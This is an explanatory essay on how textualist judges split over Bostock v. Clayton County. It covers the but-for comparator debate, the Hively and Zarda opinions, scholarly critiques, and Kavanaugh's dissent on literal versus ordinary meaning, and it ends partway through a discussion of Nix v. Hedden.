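# Disagreement among textualists in Bostock v. Clayton County

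## The case, the statute and the textualist method

In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the United States Supreme Court held by six votes to three that an employer who fires someone for being gay or transgender violates Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal law against job discrimination on grounds such as race and sex. Lawyers study the case for its result and also because the majority and both dissents claimed to follow textualism but reached opposite conclusions about the same few words. Textualism is the view that a judge should apply what a statute's words conveyed to a reasonable reader when Congress enacted it, not what its drafters wanted.

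### Three firings

Gerald Bostock worked for Clayton County, Georgia, for a decade as a child welfare advocate. After he joined a gay recreational softball league, influential people in the community allegedly made disparaging remarks about it, and the county soon fired him for conduct "unbecoming" a county employee. Donald Zarda taught skydiving at Altitude Express in New York, and the company fired him days after he mentioned that he was gay. Aimee Stephens presented as a man when a funeral home in Garden City, Michigan, hired her. In her sixth year there, she wrote to her employer that she would live and work full-time as a woman after an upcoming vacation. The funeral home fired her before the vacation began.

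The facts were disputed in at least one of the cases. The Second Circuit's ruling in *Zarda v. Altitude Express* (2018) records that Zarda told a female client he was gay before a tandem jump, in which instructor and client are strapped together. She alleged that he had touched her inappropriately and had used the disclosure as an excuse. He denied it, and the company won at trial on his separate claim under New York law. At the Supreme Court, however, the employers did not dispute why they had fired the three employees and argued only that Title VII allowed it. Zarda and Stephens both died before the Supreme Court ruled, and their estates carried on the suits.

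### The statute and the conflict over it

The provision, 42 U.S.C. § 2000e-2(a)(1), forbids an employer to refuse to hire someone, to fire someone, "or otherwise to discriminate against any individual" in pay or working conditions, "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin." A 1991 amendment also lets a plaintiff win by showing that sex was "a motivating factor" in the decision, even if the employer had other reasons. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who wrote for the majority in *Bostock*, relied on the original text rather than the amendment.

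The justices disagreed about the scope of the whole phrase "because of sex", not the meaning of the word "sex". The employers argued that in 1964 "sex" meant being male or female as determined by reproductive biology. The employees thought it had a broader meaning but conceded the point for the sake of argument, and Gorsuch assumed the employers' definition. The dispute was whether, under that definition, an employer who turns away gay or transgender people discriminates "because of" sex.

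For decades the federal courts of appeals had held that Title VII's ban on sex discrimination did not cover sexual orientation. A three-judge panel of one of these regional courts, called circuits, must follow its own circuit's precedents until the full court, sitting "en banc", or the Supreme Court overturns them. In 2015 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the agency that enforces Title VII, said that it regarded discrimination by sexual orientation as sex discrimination. The Seventh Circuit, sitting en banc, took the same view in 2017, and the Second Circuit followed in 2018 in Zarda's case. The Sixth Circuit ruled for Stephens the same year. The Eleventh Circuit, which had a contrary precedent from 1979, ruled against Bostock. The Supreme Court took up all three cases to settle the conflict.

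Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg, Stephen Breyer, Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan joined Gorsuch's opinion. Justice Samuel Alito wrote a dissent that Justice Clarence Thomas joined, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh dissented separately.

### What textualists promise

The main rival of textualism is purposivism, the view that a judge should read a statute in the way that carries out its aims. A medieval law of Bologna illustrates the difference. It prescribed severe punishment for anyone who drew blood in the streets, and a surgeon opened the vein of a man who had collapsed there in a fit. Judge Richard Posner retold the story when he concurred with Chief Judge Diane Wood's opinion in *Hively v. Ivy Tech Community College of Indiana* (2017), the Seventh Circuit's ruling on sexual orientation discrimination. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought the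 law did not apply to the surgeon. A purposivist would agree because the lawmakers wanted to prevent violence and the surgeon was practising medicine. A textualist can reach the same conclusion, but cannot rely on the lawmakers' aim alone and has to show that people reading a law of that kind understood "drew blood" to mean wounding.

Textualists look for the ordinary meaning of a phrase, which is what the phrase as a whole conveys to competent speakers in its context. Because usage changes, most of them look for the original public meaning, which is the ordinary meaning the words had for the public when Congress enacted the statute. This is distinct from what individual legislators had in mind, and it can differ from what the words suggest to a reader now.

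Gorsuch gave two reasons for this method. Congress adopts, and the President approves, only the words on the page, so judges who add to old terms or update them are amending the law without going through the legislature. People also rely on the law's original meaning to know their rights and obligations. Judge Diane Sykes, who wrote the dissent in *Hively*, had made a fuller case three years earlier. She argued that the Constitution requires both houses of Congress to pass a statute and present it to the President, and that a judge who changes its public meaning bypasses that process. She quoted Justice Antonin Scalia, the Supreme Court's best-known textualist, on why it is unfair to govern people by what a lawgiver meant rather than by what he promulgated. She also objected that her colleagues' approach left "a great deal of room for judicial discretion".

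That last promise, to constrain judges, has two parts. Textualism does limit what judges may rely on, since it excludes the drafters' private hopes and any wish to modernise the law. *Bostock* casts doubt on the second part, that the permitted materials point to a single answer.

### Three claims to one method

Gorsuch wrote that the Court normally interprets a statute according to the "ordinary public meaning" of its terms at the time of enactment. He then examined the key terms of Title VII one by one, using dictionaries and earlier decisions, and derived a rule from them.

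Alito followed *Reading Law*, the 2012 handbook by Scalia and the lexicographer Bryan Garner, in holding that a statute's words mean what they conveyed to reasonable people at the time of writing. He denied that anyone in 1964 would have taken Title VII's words to cover sexual orientation or gender identity, and he accused the majority of updating the statute and calling the result textualism. Kavanaugh agreed that ordinary meaning governs but objected that the majority had applied literal meaning, which comes from defining each word separately and combining the definitions grammatically.

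Neither dissent asked the Court to put the aims of Congress above the text. Gorsuch did not rest his answer on those aims either, and he allowed that the people who adopted the Act might not have anticipated this result. The vote is a poor measure of how many justices were textualists, because joining an opinion commits a justice to its reasoning in that case, not to a general theory. Breyer, who joined Gorsuch's opinion, had argued for purposivism throughout his career. The disagreement among declared textualists is mostly between Gorsuch and the three dissenters.

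### The earlier split in *Hively*

Kimberly Hively began teaching part-time at Ivy Tech Community College in South Bend, Indiana, in 2000. Between 2009 and 2014 she applied unsuccessfully for at least six full-time posts, and in 2014 the college did not renew her contract. She believed this was because she is a lesbian. The Seventh Circuit ruled for her 8–3, becoming the first federal court of appeals to hold that Title VII covers sexual orientation. By Chief Judge Diane Wood's count, nine other circuits had held that it does not.

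Judge Frank Easterbrook, among the most prominent textualists on the lower courts, voted with the majority and Sykes wrote the dissent, so commentators often cite the case as a quarrel between two textualists. But Easterbrook wrote nothing. He joined an opinion by Wood that does not profess textualism. She listed several ways to read a statute (its language, its legislative history, what later Congresses did, or some mixture) without choosing among them. In practice she stayed near the text, calling legislative history "notoriously malleable" and inferring nothing from Congress's failure to add sexual orientation to the list. But she relied mainly on precedent, above all *Oncale v. Sundowner Offshore Services* (1998), in which the Supreme Court allowed a man's claim of sexual harassment by other men, reasoning that a prohibition often reaches beyond the main evil it was passed to address.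 Easterbrook's vote is evidence that a committed textualist found the result and Wood's route to it acceptable, but it is little evidence of how he would have read the words himself.

Wood's main argument used a comparator, a real or imagined employee of the other sex who matches the plaintiff in every respect held fixed. She imagined Hively as a man whose partner was still a woman. A man married to a woman would, on Hively's account, have got the job, so the college had treated her worse because she is a woman. Sykes replied that this changes both sex and sexual orientation. She argued that the right comparator is a gay man, and that a college that turns away gay men and lesbians alike is not sorting people by sex. Wood answered that holding orientation fixed assumes what the court had to decide, namely whether orientation can be separated from sex.

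Sykes's deeper objection concerned method. She argued that comparators help courts identify an employer's motive but not a statute's meaning, because "Ordinary people do not use abstract thought experiments to ascribe meaning to texts." She thought it obvious that a reasonable English speaker in 1964 would not have understood a ban on discrimination because of sex to include sexual orientation. As further evidence, she cited later statutes, such as the Violence Against Women Act, that list "sex" and "sexual orientation" side by side.

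Sykes and Wood agreed that the law's scope does not depend on what members of the 1964 Congress intended or foresaw, and both relied on *Oncale* for this. They disagreed about what the law's words conveyed.

In one concurrence, Judge Joel Flaum, joined by Judge Kenneth Ripple, relied almost entirely on the text. He reasoned that homosexuality is by definition attraction to people of the same sex, so an employer cannot act on it without also acting on the employee's own sex, and that the 1991 amendment requires only that sex be one factor among others. Sykes also relied on the text but reached the opposite conclusion. Posner, in the other concurrence, agreed with Flaum on the outcome and with Sykes on the history. He accepted that people in 1964 would not have thought that an employer who dismissed a lesbian had dismissed her for being a woman. He voted for Hively anyway, on the basis of what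 he called "judicial interpretive updating", giving an old statute a meaning that fits present understanding, and he wanted his colleagues to admit that they were doing the same.

Posner and Sykes therefore agreed about the original meaning but disagreed about whether it binds a judge. Flaum, like Sykes, looked to the text for the answer, but he read it differently. He never invoked original public meaning, however, and cited dictionaries from 1964 and from his own day without distinguishing between them. His dispute with Sykes over what the text means recurred in *Bostock*, and a shared commitment to the text does not resolve it.

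### The Second Circuit's opinions in *Zarda*

A year later the full Second Circuit ruled for Zarda's estate by ten votes to three, in eight opinions. Chief Judge Robert Katzmann, writing for the majority, called the text the "lodestar" of interpretation, but he also saw some use in legislative history and read Title VII broadly to achieve equal opportunity. Sykes had objected that changing Hively's sex in the comparison changed two variables, her sex and her sexual orientation. Katzmann replied that this supported his position, because if changing her sex also changes her orientation, then orientation depends on sex. Sykes had also asked how a reader in 1964 would have understood the statute, and Katzmann noted that this test would have excluded sexual harassment too. In 1974 a trial court had dismissed a harassment claim on the ground that the woman had suffered for refusing an affair with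 her supervisor, not for being a woman. The appeals court reversed, and it is now settled that Title VII covers harassment.

Judge José Cabranes concurred only in the judgment. His brief reasoning, as Religion Clause (2018) summarised it, was that sexual orientation is a function of sex. Above the Law's *Fast Times At 40 Foley* (2018) reprinted his closing line, "That should be the end of the analysis," and its footnote, a quotation from the Greek poet Callimachus meaning that a big book is a big evil.

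Judge Gerard Lynch, who wrote the lead dissent, is harder to classify. He did not dispute the majority's definition of "sex" but argued, as a textualist would, that his colleagues had misconceived the "fundamental public meaning" of Title VII's language. His evidence, however, was largely the history of the Act, including the reason for adding "sex" to it, which he said was to secure equal treatment for women in employment. Religion Clause classed all three dissents as resting mainly on legislative history and the drafters' intent. A critic writing for the American Constitution Society (2018) noted that Lynch's side also stressed what the public of 1964 would have expected. History can be evidence of those expectations without any appeal to the drafters' wishes, and Alito used it that way in 2020. Judge Debra Ann Livingston (2018) joined most of Lynch's opinion and rejected the majority's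 claim that sexual orientation discrimination is a "subset" of sex discrimination.

The appointing president's party does not explain these votes well. Obama appointed Lynch, and Republican presidents appointed five of the eight judges in the *Hively* majority.

Katzmann had offered four arguments, and his colleagues did not all accept the same ones. Eight of the thirteen judges accepted that an employer who objects to same-sex relationships discriminates by the employee's own sex, just as an employer who objects to interracial marriage discriminates by race. Seven accepted the argument from the phrase "because of sex", and six the argument that such employers enforce stereotypes about men and women. Only five accepted the comparative test, which asks whether the employer would have treated the same person differently but for that person's sex. Two years later Gorsuch made that test the centre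 of the Supreme Court's opinion.

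## The majority's reading: sex as a but-for cause

Gorsuch built the test from four terms in the statute, which he interpreted one at a time before turning to the three firings. His critics accept most of the steps but object to how he imagined a fired employee as a person of the other sex.

### From four terms to a rule

The Supreme Court assumed the employers' biological definition of "sex." This did not weaken the employees' case, because Gorsuch's reasoning depends on the words around "sex" in the statute.

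The most important of these terms is "because of". Gorsuch took its meaning from *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009), a case about age discrimination, and *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013), a case about retaliation under Title VII. Those decisions read "because of" to mean "by reason of" or "on account of", and to require but-for causation. A but-for cause is a factor without which the outcome would not have happened. To find one, Gorsuch wrote, a court changes one thing at a time and sees whether the outcome changes.

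An outcome can have several but-for causes. If a crash happened both because one driver ran a red light and because the other failed to signal a turn, each mistake is a but-for cause. An employer therefore cannot escape liability by citing a factor besides sex that also contributed to a firing. Gorsuch noted that Congress has used "solely" and "primarily because of" in other statutes but put neither in Title VII.

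Gorsuch called this standard "traditional". Sperino (2023) disputes this in *The Causation Canon*, arguing that the Court's practice of reading any causal wording as but-for causation did not exist until 2013 and was not certain until 2020, and that a cursory look at forty years of its own cases refutes the claim that the practice is ancient. Her criticism does not by itself help the employers, since Gorsuch regarded the but-for test as the harder one for an employee to pass. *Dimensional Disparate Treatment* (Eidelson, 2022) makes a more important point here, that *Gross* and *Nassar* have little bearing on the question in *Bostock*. Those cases concerned employers with mixed motives, and the Court held that the forbidden reason must have been decisive. In *Bostock* everyone agreed on the employers' reason, and the question was whether Title VII forbade it.

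Gorsuch took the meaning of "discriminate" from a 1954 dictionary, which defined it as making a difference in treatment or favour of one person compared with others. Discriminating against someone therefore means treating that person worse than others who are similarly situated, and earlier decisions required that the difference be intentional. Gorsuch did not explain what makes two employees "similarly situated", which is the subject of much of the later argument.

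"Discriminate" has another dictionary sense, treating people by category, which Gorsuch granted has some intuitive appeal. A court using it would compare how a policy affects women as a whole with how it affects men as a whole. He rejected it because the provision contains the word "individual" three times, once directly after "discriminate against". Congress could instead have forbidden employers "to prefer one sex to the other". An employer who fires a woman for refusing his sexual advances therefore cannot defend himself by showing that he generally favours women. Likewise, an employer who fires Hannah for being insufficiently feminine and Bob for being insufficiently masculine may treat the sexes about equally as groups, but he has wronged two individuals and doubled his liability.

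Under the majority's rule, an employer violates Title VII by intentionally firing an individual employee based in part on sex. Gorsuch restated this as a test of whether changing the employee's sex would have led the employer to make a different choice, and he treated the two versions as equivalent. But the first concerns the employer's reasons, and the second concerns what would have happened in an imagined case. A reader who doubts that they always give the same result will doubt much of the argument that follows.

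To apply the rule, Gorsuch imagined a man and a woman who are both attracted to men and whom their employer sees as differing only in sex. If the employer fires the man for this attraction, it penalizes him for a trait it tolerates in the woman. Gorsuch applied the same reasoning to an employee who was identified as male at birth and now identifies as a woman. An employer who fires her but keeps an otherwise identical employee identified as female at birth has fired her because of her sex.

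Gorsuch also imagined an office party hosted by an employer with a policy of firing anyone he knows to be gay. A model employee introduces a manager to Susan, the employee's wife. Whether the employee keeps the job depends on whether the employee is a man or a woman. The employer may say that he cares only about homosexuality and has nothing against either sex. Gorsuch answered that this motive doesn't matter, just as burning down a neighbour's house is arson even if the arsonist only wanted a better view.

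### What the three precedents settle

Gorsuch found support in three earlier decisions. In *Phillips v. Martin Marietta Corp.* (1971), a company allegedly refused to hire women with young children but hired men with children of the same age. The company argued that it had turned away mothers rather than women and that it preferred to hire women overall, but the Court rejected both arguments.

The employer in *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978) made women pay more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. Nobody accused the employer of hostility to women, and its statistics seemed accurate. But an individual woman might pay more and still die as early as a man. The Court held that a rule can be fair to the sexes as groups and still discriminate against an individual.

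In *Oncale*, the harassment case both sides had relied on in *Hively*, the plaintiff and his harassers were all men. He could sue because he alleged that they would not have treated a woman the same way. Gorsuch also used the case against the argument that Congress had never thought of applying Title VII to gay and transgender employees.

These cases settle three points against the employers. What an employer calls its practice is irrelevant, sex need not be the main cause, and harming men and women equally is no defense. The cases help less with the choice of comparator. In *Manhart*, a court could change only the woman's sex and see that her contribution would have been smaller. In *Phillips*, the comparator was a father of young children, and the company could not propose another because a man cannot be a mother. In *Bostock*, the employers could propose another comparator, a gay woman.

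### Which traits stay fixed

Like Sykes in *Hively*, the employers wanted the court to hold sexual orientation fixed and compare Bostock instead with a woman attracted to women. Clayton County would have fired her just as quickly, they argued, so sex made no difference. The Solicitor General, who represents the federal government in the Supreme Court, made the same argument, which Lederman (2019) discussed in *Thoughts on the SG's “Lesbian Comparator” Argument* a month before the hearing in *Bostock*.

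The table uses four hypothetical employees to show the disagreement. Their employer fires all the staff he knows to be gay and nobody else. The last two columns show what he would do if the employee's sex were different. One column holds fixed the sex the employee is attracted to, and the other holds fixed the employee's orientation.

| Employee | Employer's decision | Other sex, attracted to the same people | Other sex, same orientation |
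|---|---|---|---|
| Man attracted to men | Fires him | Woman attracted to men: keeps her | Woman attracted to women: fires her |
| Woman attracted to women | Fires her | Man attracted to women: keeps him | Man attracted to men: fires him |
| Man attracted to women | Keeps him | Woman attracted to women: fires her | Woman attracted to men: keeps her |
| Woman attracted to men | Keeps her | Man attracted to men: fires him | Man attracted to women: keeps him |

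Nobody disputes the entries in the table. Sex is a but-for cause in every row of the third column, because the decision reverses, and in no row of the fourth, because the decision stays the same.

Any two of these facts determine the third: the employee's sex, the sex to which the employee is attracted, and whether those sexes are the same. A court that changes the employee's sex must therefore also change one of the other two, so neither side can follow the instruction to change "one thing at a time" here.

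Berman and Krishnamurthi (2021) argue in *Bostock Was Bogus* that Gorsuch obscured the employer's motive by describing the two employees in his example as identical in the employer's mind except for their sex. The employer also saw one as gay and the other as straight, and he acted because of that difference. Alito had made the same objection in his dissent.

Under the employers' comparator, an employer who fired a gay man but would have kept a lesbian would still be guilty of sex discrimination, as the employers conceded. Some people do dislike gay men but not lesbians. The employers claimed that Title VII permits a consistent ban on gay staff, both men and women.

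The same choice arises for Stephens. Gorsuch held fixed that she identified as a woman and changed the sex identified at her birth. Someone who instead held fixed that she was transgender would compare her with a transgender man, whom the funeral home might also have fired. Even so, Berman and Krishnamurthi think the ruling on gender identity was defensible on textualist premises but the ruling on sexual orientation was not.

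### The majority's replies

Gorsuch addressed the employers' comparator only late in his opinion. His first answer was that it would matter only if Title VII compared men and women as groups, or required sex to be the sole or primary cause of a firing, and that Title VII does neither. He wrote that an employer who fires both gay men and lesbians "doubles its liability". Berman and Krishnamurthi object that this assumes each firing is unlawful, which was the question in dispute. The employers also don't need to compare groups, because comparing Bostock with a lesbian version of himself is a comparison between two individuals, as Gorsuch's was.

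Gorsuch gave a better answer with a hypothetical employer who wants to bring back the workplace of the 1950s and hires only men as mechanics and only women as secretaries. If he rejects a qualified woman who applies to be a mechanic, sex is a but-for cause, because he would have hired a man. But this employer could also object that the comparison changes two things, the applicant's sex and her defiance of 1950s gender roles. He would say that she should be compared with a man who defies those roles by applying to be a secretary. He would reject that man too, so by his argument he did not reject her because of her sex.

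No one would accept this defence, yet it has the same structure as the employers' argument in *Bostock*. If the table listed the job each person applied for instead of the sex they are attracted to, the pattern would be the same, with the employer refusing women who apply to be mechanics and men who apply to be secretaries. Anyone who prefers the lesbian comparator must therefore explain why it is right for Bostock when its counterpart is wrong for the mechanic. One possible explanation is that people commonly recognise sexual orientation as a trait in its own right, whereas defiance of 1950s gender roles is a category invented for the argument. That may be a good reason, but it concerns how people ordinarily classify one another, not causation.

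Interracial couples raise the same difficulty. Alito argued that an employer's objection to same-sex attraction applies "equally to men and women". The Volokh Conspiracy's *Textualism and Purposivism in Today's Supreme Court Decision* (2020) reworded his sentence to describe an employer who objects to interracial relationships. That objection applies equally to white and black employees, yet courts have long treated it as race discrimination. Alito distinguished the two cases by arguing that discrimination against gay people, unlike discrimination against interracial couples, does not come from a historical project to subjugate one of the groups. The post answered that courts do not require any wish to subjugate, and that Alito himself has voted to strike down racial preferences that had no such aim. His distinction is also a problem for a textualist because "race" and "sex" appear in the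 same list, governed by the same "because of".

Gorsuch used a window example to answer the employers' narrower question of how sex can be necessary to a result that a person of the other sex would also have suffered. He imagined someone opening a window because the house is too warm and the air outside is cool. The heat inside and the cool air outside are both but-for causes, even though the person would also have opened the window if the house had been cold and the day warm. In the same way, being male and being attracted to men can combine to get an employee fired, and so can being female and being attracted to women.

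The window example answers the puzzle by showing that a factor can be necessary in one case even though the opposite factor, combined with different circumstances, would have led to the same outcome. But it works only because Gorsuch had already chosen the indoor and outdoor temperatures as his two variables. Someone might instead describe the case by the outdoor temperature and whether opening the window would make the house more comfortable. If the weather changes but opening the window would still make the house more comfortable, you still open it. The example therefore doesn't show which variables to use.

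The employers also described an application form on which gay and transgender applicants tick a box. Someone removes every other clue to the applicants' sex, and the employer rejects everyone who ticked the box without learning whether they are men or women. Alito imagined a similar policy. When he put a case of this kind to Pamela Karlan, who argued for the employees, she acknowledged that this "might be the rare case" where an employer could discriminate based on orientation without discriminating based on sex.

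Gorsuch imagined a job application form with a single box for applicants who are "either black or Catholic". An employer who rejected everyone who ticked it would be discriminating by race or religion, even if he never learned which applied to whom. Berman and Krishnamurthi reject the analogy because everyone who ticks that box has at least one protected trait that the employer won't accept, whereas an employer who rejects gay applicants is willing to hire both men and women.

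Koppelman's *Bostock and Textualism* (2022) gives a more convincing example. A business owner orders a manager never to hire black applicants and never to report turning one away. The owner is responsible for the discrimination even though he knows nothing about any individual case. Similarly, someone has to compare the applicant's sex with the sex of the people to whom the applicant is attracted, even if the applicant does so while filling in the form. The employer's ignorance is therefore no defence if the sorting depends on sex in the relevant sense, but whether it does is still in question.

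Gorsuch's second reply about the form was to challenge readers to write instructions for the box, for someone who does not know the words "homosexual" and "transgender", without using "man", "woman", "sex" or a synonym. Dorf, in *Does Justice Gorsuch's Magnificent Opinion … Redeem Textualism?* (2020), called this brilliant. The challenge proves that nobody can define homosexuality without mentioning sex, but not that an employer who acts on homosexuality acts because of "such individual's" sex. An applicant can follow the instruction "tick if you are attracted to both men and women" without thinking about his or her own sex, even though it contains two of the forbidden words.

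### Can a plaintiff choose any comparator?

Some of the majority's defenders hold that if both comparators are legitimate, an employee wins whenever either of them shows a difference. Berman and Krishnamurthi try to refute this view with an invented plaintiff, Costock, who is fired for supporting the University of Alabama's football team by a boss who supports the rival team from Georgia. By coincidence, every girl in Costock's fourth-grade class grew up to support Georgia. His lawyer argues that if Costock had been a girl in that class, he would have supported Georgia and kept his job, so he was fired because of his sex.

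Critics of the majority think the lawyer's argument in the Costock example is absurd because it keeps a fact the boss cared nothing about, the fourth-grade class, and discards the one that moved him to act, Costock's football loyalty. They derive from this a "Principle of Conservation in Motivational Analysis": when changing one fact forces a court to change others, it must not give up a fact known to be among the actor's reasons in order to keep one that probably was not. Everyone in *Bostock* accepted that the county fired Bostock for being gay. There was no evidence that it minded attraction to men in itself, since nobody supposed that it fired straight women. So the woman imagined in Bostock's place must be gay, and if the county would have fired her too, his sex was not a but-for cause. The critics admit that they do not know what the county would have done, but they object to the Court's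 broad rule because it also condemns an employer who would have fired her.

Some critics also object to an earlier step in the majority's argument, its equation of "because of" with but-for causation. In their example, Libby, a member of the Libertarian Party, stops at a party meeting on the way to a restaurant, and another diner takes the last table minutes before Libby arrives. Libby would have eaten there if not for the party membership, but nobody would say that the restaurant turned Libby away because of it, since the staff knew nothing about it. In a law about discrimination, "because of" refers to an employer's reasons, and not every but-for cause is a reason.

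The dispute with Koppelman is mostly about what the employer's reason was. Koppelman has argued since 1988 that discrimination against gay people is sex discrimination, and he declares a personal stake in the *Bostock* decision (Koppelman 2020). He and the law professor William Eskridge also made this argument to the Court in a brief. He accepts the distinction between causes and reasons but thinks it does not hurt his argument, because he thinks sex is always among the reasons. On his definition, a person discriminates on the basis of a trait if the decision depends on whether the trait is present. An employee who dates women is gay only if that employee is a woman, so an employer who fires her for being gay has to act on her being a woman.

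Koppelman treats "homosexual" as shorthand for two categories, men attracted to men and women attracted to women. Firing people in one of them would be sex discrimination, and he does not see how adding the other and giving both a single name could make it lawful. He compares this to *Pace v. Alabama* (1883), in which the Supreme Court upheld a heavier penalty for interracial sex because it applied equally to both partners. The Court rejected that reasoning in *McLaughlin v. Florida* (1964), the year Congress passed Title VII. Koppelman also applies the conservation principle to Homer Plessy, whom Louisiana prosecuted for sitting in a railway car reserved for white passengers. The state could say that it objected to people who flout "established usages, customs and traditions" and would remove a white passenger from the black car for the same reason. Under the principle, which holds the flouting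 fixed, Plessy's race would have made no difference.

Koppelman extends this argument to *Phillips*. Berman and Krishnamurthi had argued that the case is different because only women can be mothers. Koppelman replies that the company could have achieved much the same result by refusing to hire "nontraditional parents of young children", a label that fits some men too.

His examples show that the conservation principle depends heavily on how a court describes the employer's motive. If the court describes it as hostility to gay people, the principle requires the lesbian comparator, but if the court describes it as hostility to men who love men and to women who love women, sex is already part of the motive that the court must preserve. The Costock example doesn't help a court choose between these descriptions, because football loyalty has nothing to do with sex, however it is described. Berman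 and Krishnamurthi acknowledge that this difference might matter to ordinary meaning, but they think that anyone who would exempt *Bostock* from the principle needs to show why it does not apply.

They call the analogy with interracial couples "structurally perfect" and accept that, on a proper textualist reading, Title VII does not cover an employee fired for having a spouse of another race. They see this as a reason to give up textualism, and they think the result in *Bostock* is probably legally right for reasons that a textualist cannot use. Koppelman, who is not a textualist either, thinks the text left Gorsuch no room to rule the other way, but he ends by wondering whether a text that such careful readers understand so differently can constrain judges at all.

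### An employer who fires bisexual staff

Berman and Krishnamurthi also describe a case that is a problem for Gorsuch's own test. An employer fires Dana, a bisexual man, for being bisexual. If Dana were a woman who dated men and women, she would still be bisexual, and the employer would still fire her. The comparator is not in dispute here, because Dana's orientation and the people to whom Dana is attracted both stay the same. A court can therefore change only Dana's sex, as the test requires, and it would find that sex was not a but-for cause. Applied literally, the test protects gay and straight employees but not bisexual ones, although lawyers generally understand *Bostock* to forbid discrimination by sexual orientation as such.

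The result of the but-for test depends on what the employer objects to. Suppose he objects to any same-sex relationship. He fires Dana, a man, for dating men, but he would also have fired Dana as a woman for dating women. Dana's sex determines which relationships offend him, but not whether Dana keeps the job. This employer relies in part on sex, so he breaks Gorsuch's rule as Gorsuch first stated it, but he passes the but-for test, which was supposed to restate that rule. The 1991 amendment might cover this case, since Gorsuch recognised that under it an employee can sometimes win even if sex was not a but-for cause. An employer who objects only to bisexual people is harder to hold liable under any of these rules, because the employee's own sex plays no part in his objection.

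### Replacing the test

Eidelson thinks the decision was right and the but-for test is inadequate. Without a principle for deciding what to hold constant, he writes, the test is "vacuous" rather than simple. He borrows a distinction from philosophy between a determinable property, such as colour, and its determinates, such as red and blue. Courts have usually read "because of such individual's sex" to mean "because of the individual's being male or being female", which replaces the determinable with a list of its determinates. Eidelson reads it to cover a decision based on any fact about what the person is like in respect of sex, including relational facts. In the case of race, for example, these include being of a different race from one's spouse or of the same race as most of the staff.

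On this account, Clayton County fired Bostock because his sex was the same as that of the people he was attracted to, which is a fact about him with respect to sex. He therefore did not need to show that a woman would have kept the job, and the employers' comparator is irrelevant. The account also covers an employer who fires Dana for having same-sex relationships, regardless of how he would have treated Dana if Dana were a woman. It is less obvious that the account covers an employer who objects only to Dana's attraction to more than one sex.

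In *Supreme Confusion About Causality at the Supreme Court* (2022), the Yale law professor Issa Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Robin Dembroff call for a more thorough change. They trace the Court's reasoning to a misuse of principles from tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligent driving, which is where Gorsuch's example of the red light and the missing turn signal comes from. They argue that this reasoning tends to narrow the protection that discrimination law gives. They would instead look for a social explanation of the employer's decision in the stereotypes and expectations attached to being a man or a woman. An employer who fires a man for loving men enforces an expectation about men, and a court can see this without imagining him as a woman. This approach requires judges to go well beyond dictionary definitions and know what a society expects of each sex.

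Clarke (2023), in *Sex Discrimination Formalism*, doubts that there is a single test of formal equality between the sexes. Courts use at least three, which lead to different results in cases about bisexual and nonbinary employees, pregnancy and dress codes. None of the tests neatly matches the leading theories of what makes discrimination wrong, but Clarke argues that courts in recent cases have used them to reach results consistent with those theories. If so, the choice of comparator in *Bostock* may partly reflect views about discrimination that are not stated in the argument from "because of" to but-for causation.

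Eidelson, by contrast, argues that textualists can accept his account as the statute's ordinary meaning, because a reader who knows that legislatures write in general terms would look for one reading of "because of such individual's" that fits every trait the statute lists. He concedes that calling it sex discrimination to fire a man for being gay sounds odd in everyday speech. Gorsuch similarly conceded that the employees would probably have told a friend they lost their jobs for being gay or transgender, but he held that conversational habits do not control the legal question. Kavanaugh thought those habits were much better evidence of the statute's meaning than Gorsuch did.

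## Literal meaning and ordinary meaning in Justice Kavanaugh's dissent

Kavanaugh's dissent assumed, for the sake of argument, that firing someone for being gay may involve a distinction based on sex "as a very literal matter", so it does not depend on finding a mistake in Gorsuch's but-for test. He argued that the employees still had to show either that courts follow the literal meaning of a statute when it conflicts with the ordinary meaning, or that the ordinary meaning of "discriminate because of sex" includes discrimination by sexual orientation. He thought both claims were false. He analysed only sexual orientation, but a footnote added that his reasoning would apply "in much the same way" to gender identity.

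### Literal, ordinary and technical meaning

The literal meaning of a phrase covers everything that fits the combined definitions of its words. Its ordinary meaning also depends on how people normally use the phrase, which those definitions do not include.

Kavanaugh gave everyday examples of phrases whose ordinary meaning differs from their literal meaning. An "American flag" could literally be any flag made in America, but people use the phrase to mean the Stars and Stripes. A "cold war" could be any war fought in winter, but people mean a conflict that stops short of open fighting. A "washing machine" could be a machine for washing anything, but people mean one that washes clothes.

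The gap between literal and ordinary meaning differs across Kavanaugh's three examples. Every washing machine is literally a machine for washing, but speakers use the phrase for only one type. A cold war is neither cold nor, in the usual sense, a war, so its ordinary meaning lies outside the literal one. A Stars and Stripes sewn in China is still an American flag, so ordinary meaning can be wider than Kavanaugh's literal version as well as narrower. In all three cases, someone who knew each word but had never heard the phrase could not be sure what speakers use it for.

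A word can also have a technical meaning in a trade, a science or the law. Lawyers take technical meanings from statutory definitions and precedent. In law, for instance, a "person" usually includes a corporation. Kavanaugh's contrast between literal and ordinary meaning leaves little room for technical meanings, although he quoted the law professor John Manning, who says that dictionary definitions often miss the background conventions of language, and of legal language in particular. If Manning is right, a reasonable reader of statutes has to know something about how lawyers use language.

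### Aircraft, tomatoes, privacy and guns

Kavanaugh listed decisions going back to 1889 in which the Court had preferred ordinary meaning. Gorsuch accepted one of the best known, Justice Holmes's 1931 decision in *McBoyle v. United States*. McBoyle had moved a stolen airplane from Illinois to Oklahoma and received three years in prison under a 1919 law against transporting stolen motor vehicles. The law defined these as cars, trucks, motorcycles and "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". Holmes granted that the word "vehicle" could include an aircraft, but held that in everyday speech it "calls up the picture of a thing moving on land".

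Holmes had reasons beyond how people use the word "vehicle" in everyday speech. Everything Congress listed runs on the ground, as does everything covered by earlier state laws with similar wording. A 1930 tariff act defined "vehicle" to exclude aircraft. Holmes also thought it fair to warn people of a criminal penalty in language that "the common world will understand", a consideration with less force for a civil statute like Title VII.

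Justice Horace Gray had to decide in *Nix v. Hedden* (1893) whether tomatoes were fruit or vegetables, because the Tariff Act of 1883 taxed imported vegetables but not imported fruit. Importers suing to recover the duty on their tomatoes used dictionaries to show that a tomato is botanically a fruit. Gray held that tomatoes are vegetables in the common language of the people, who eat them with the main course and not for dessert.

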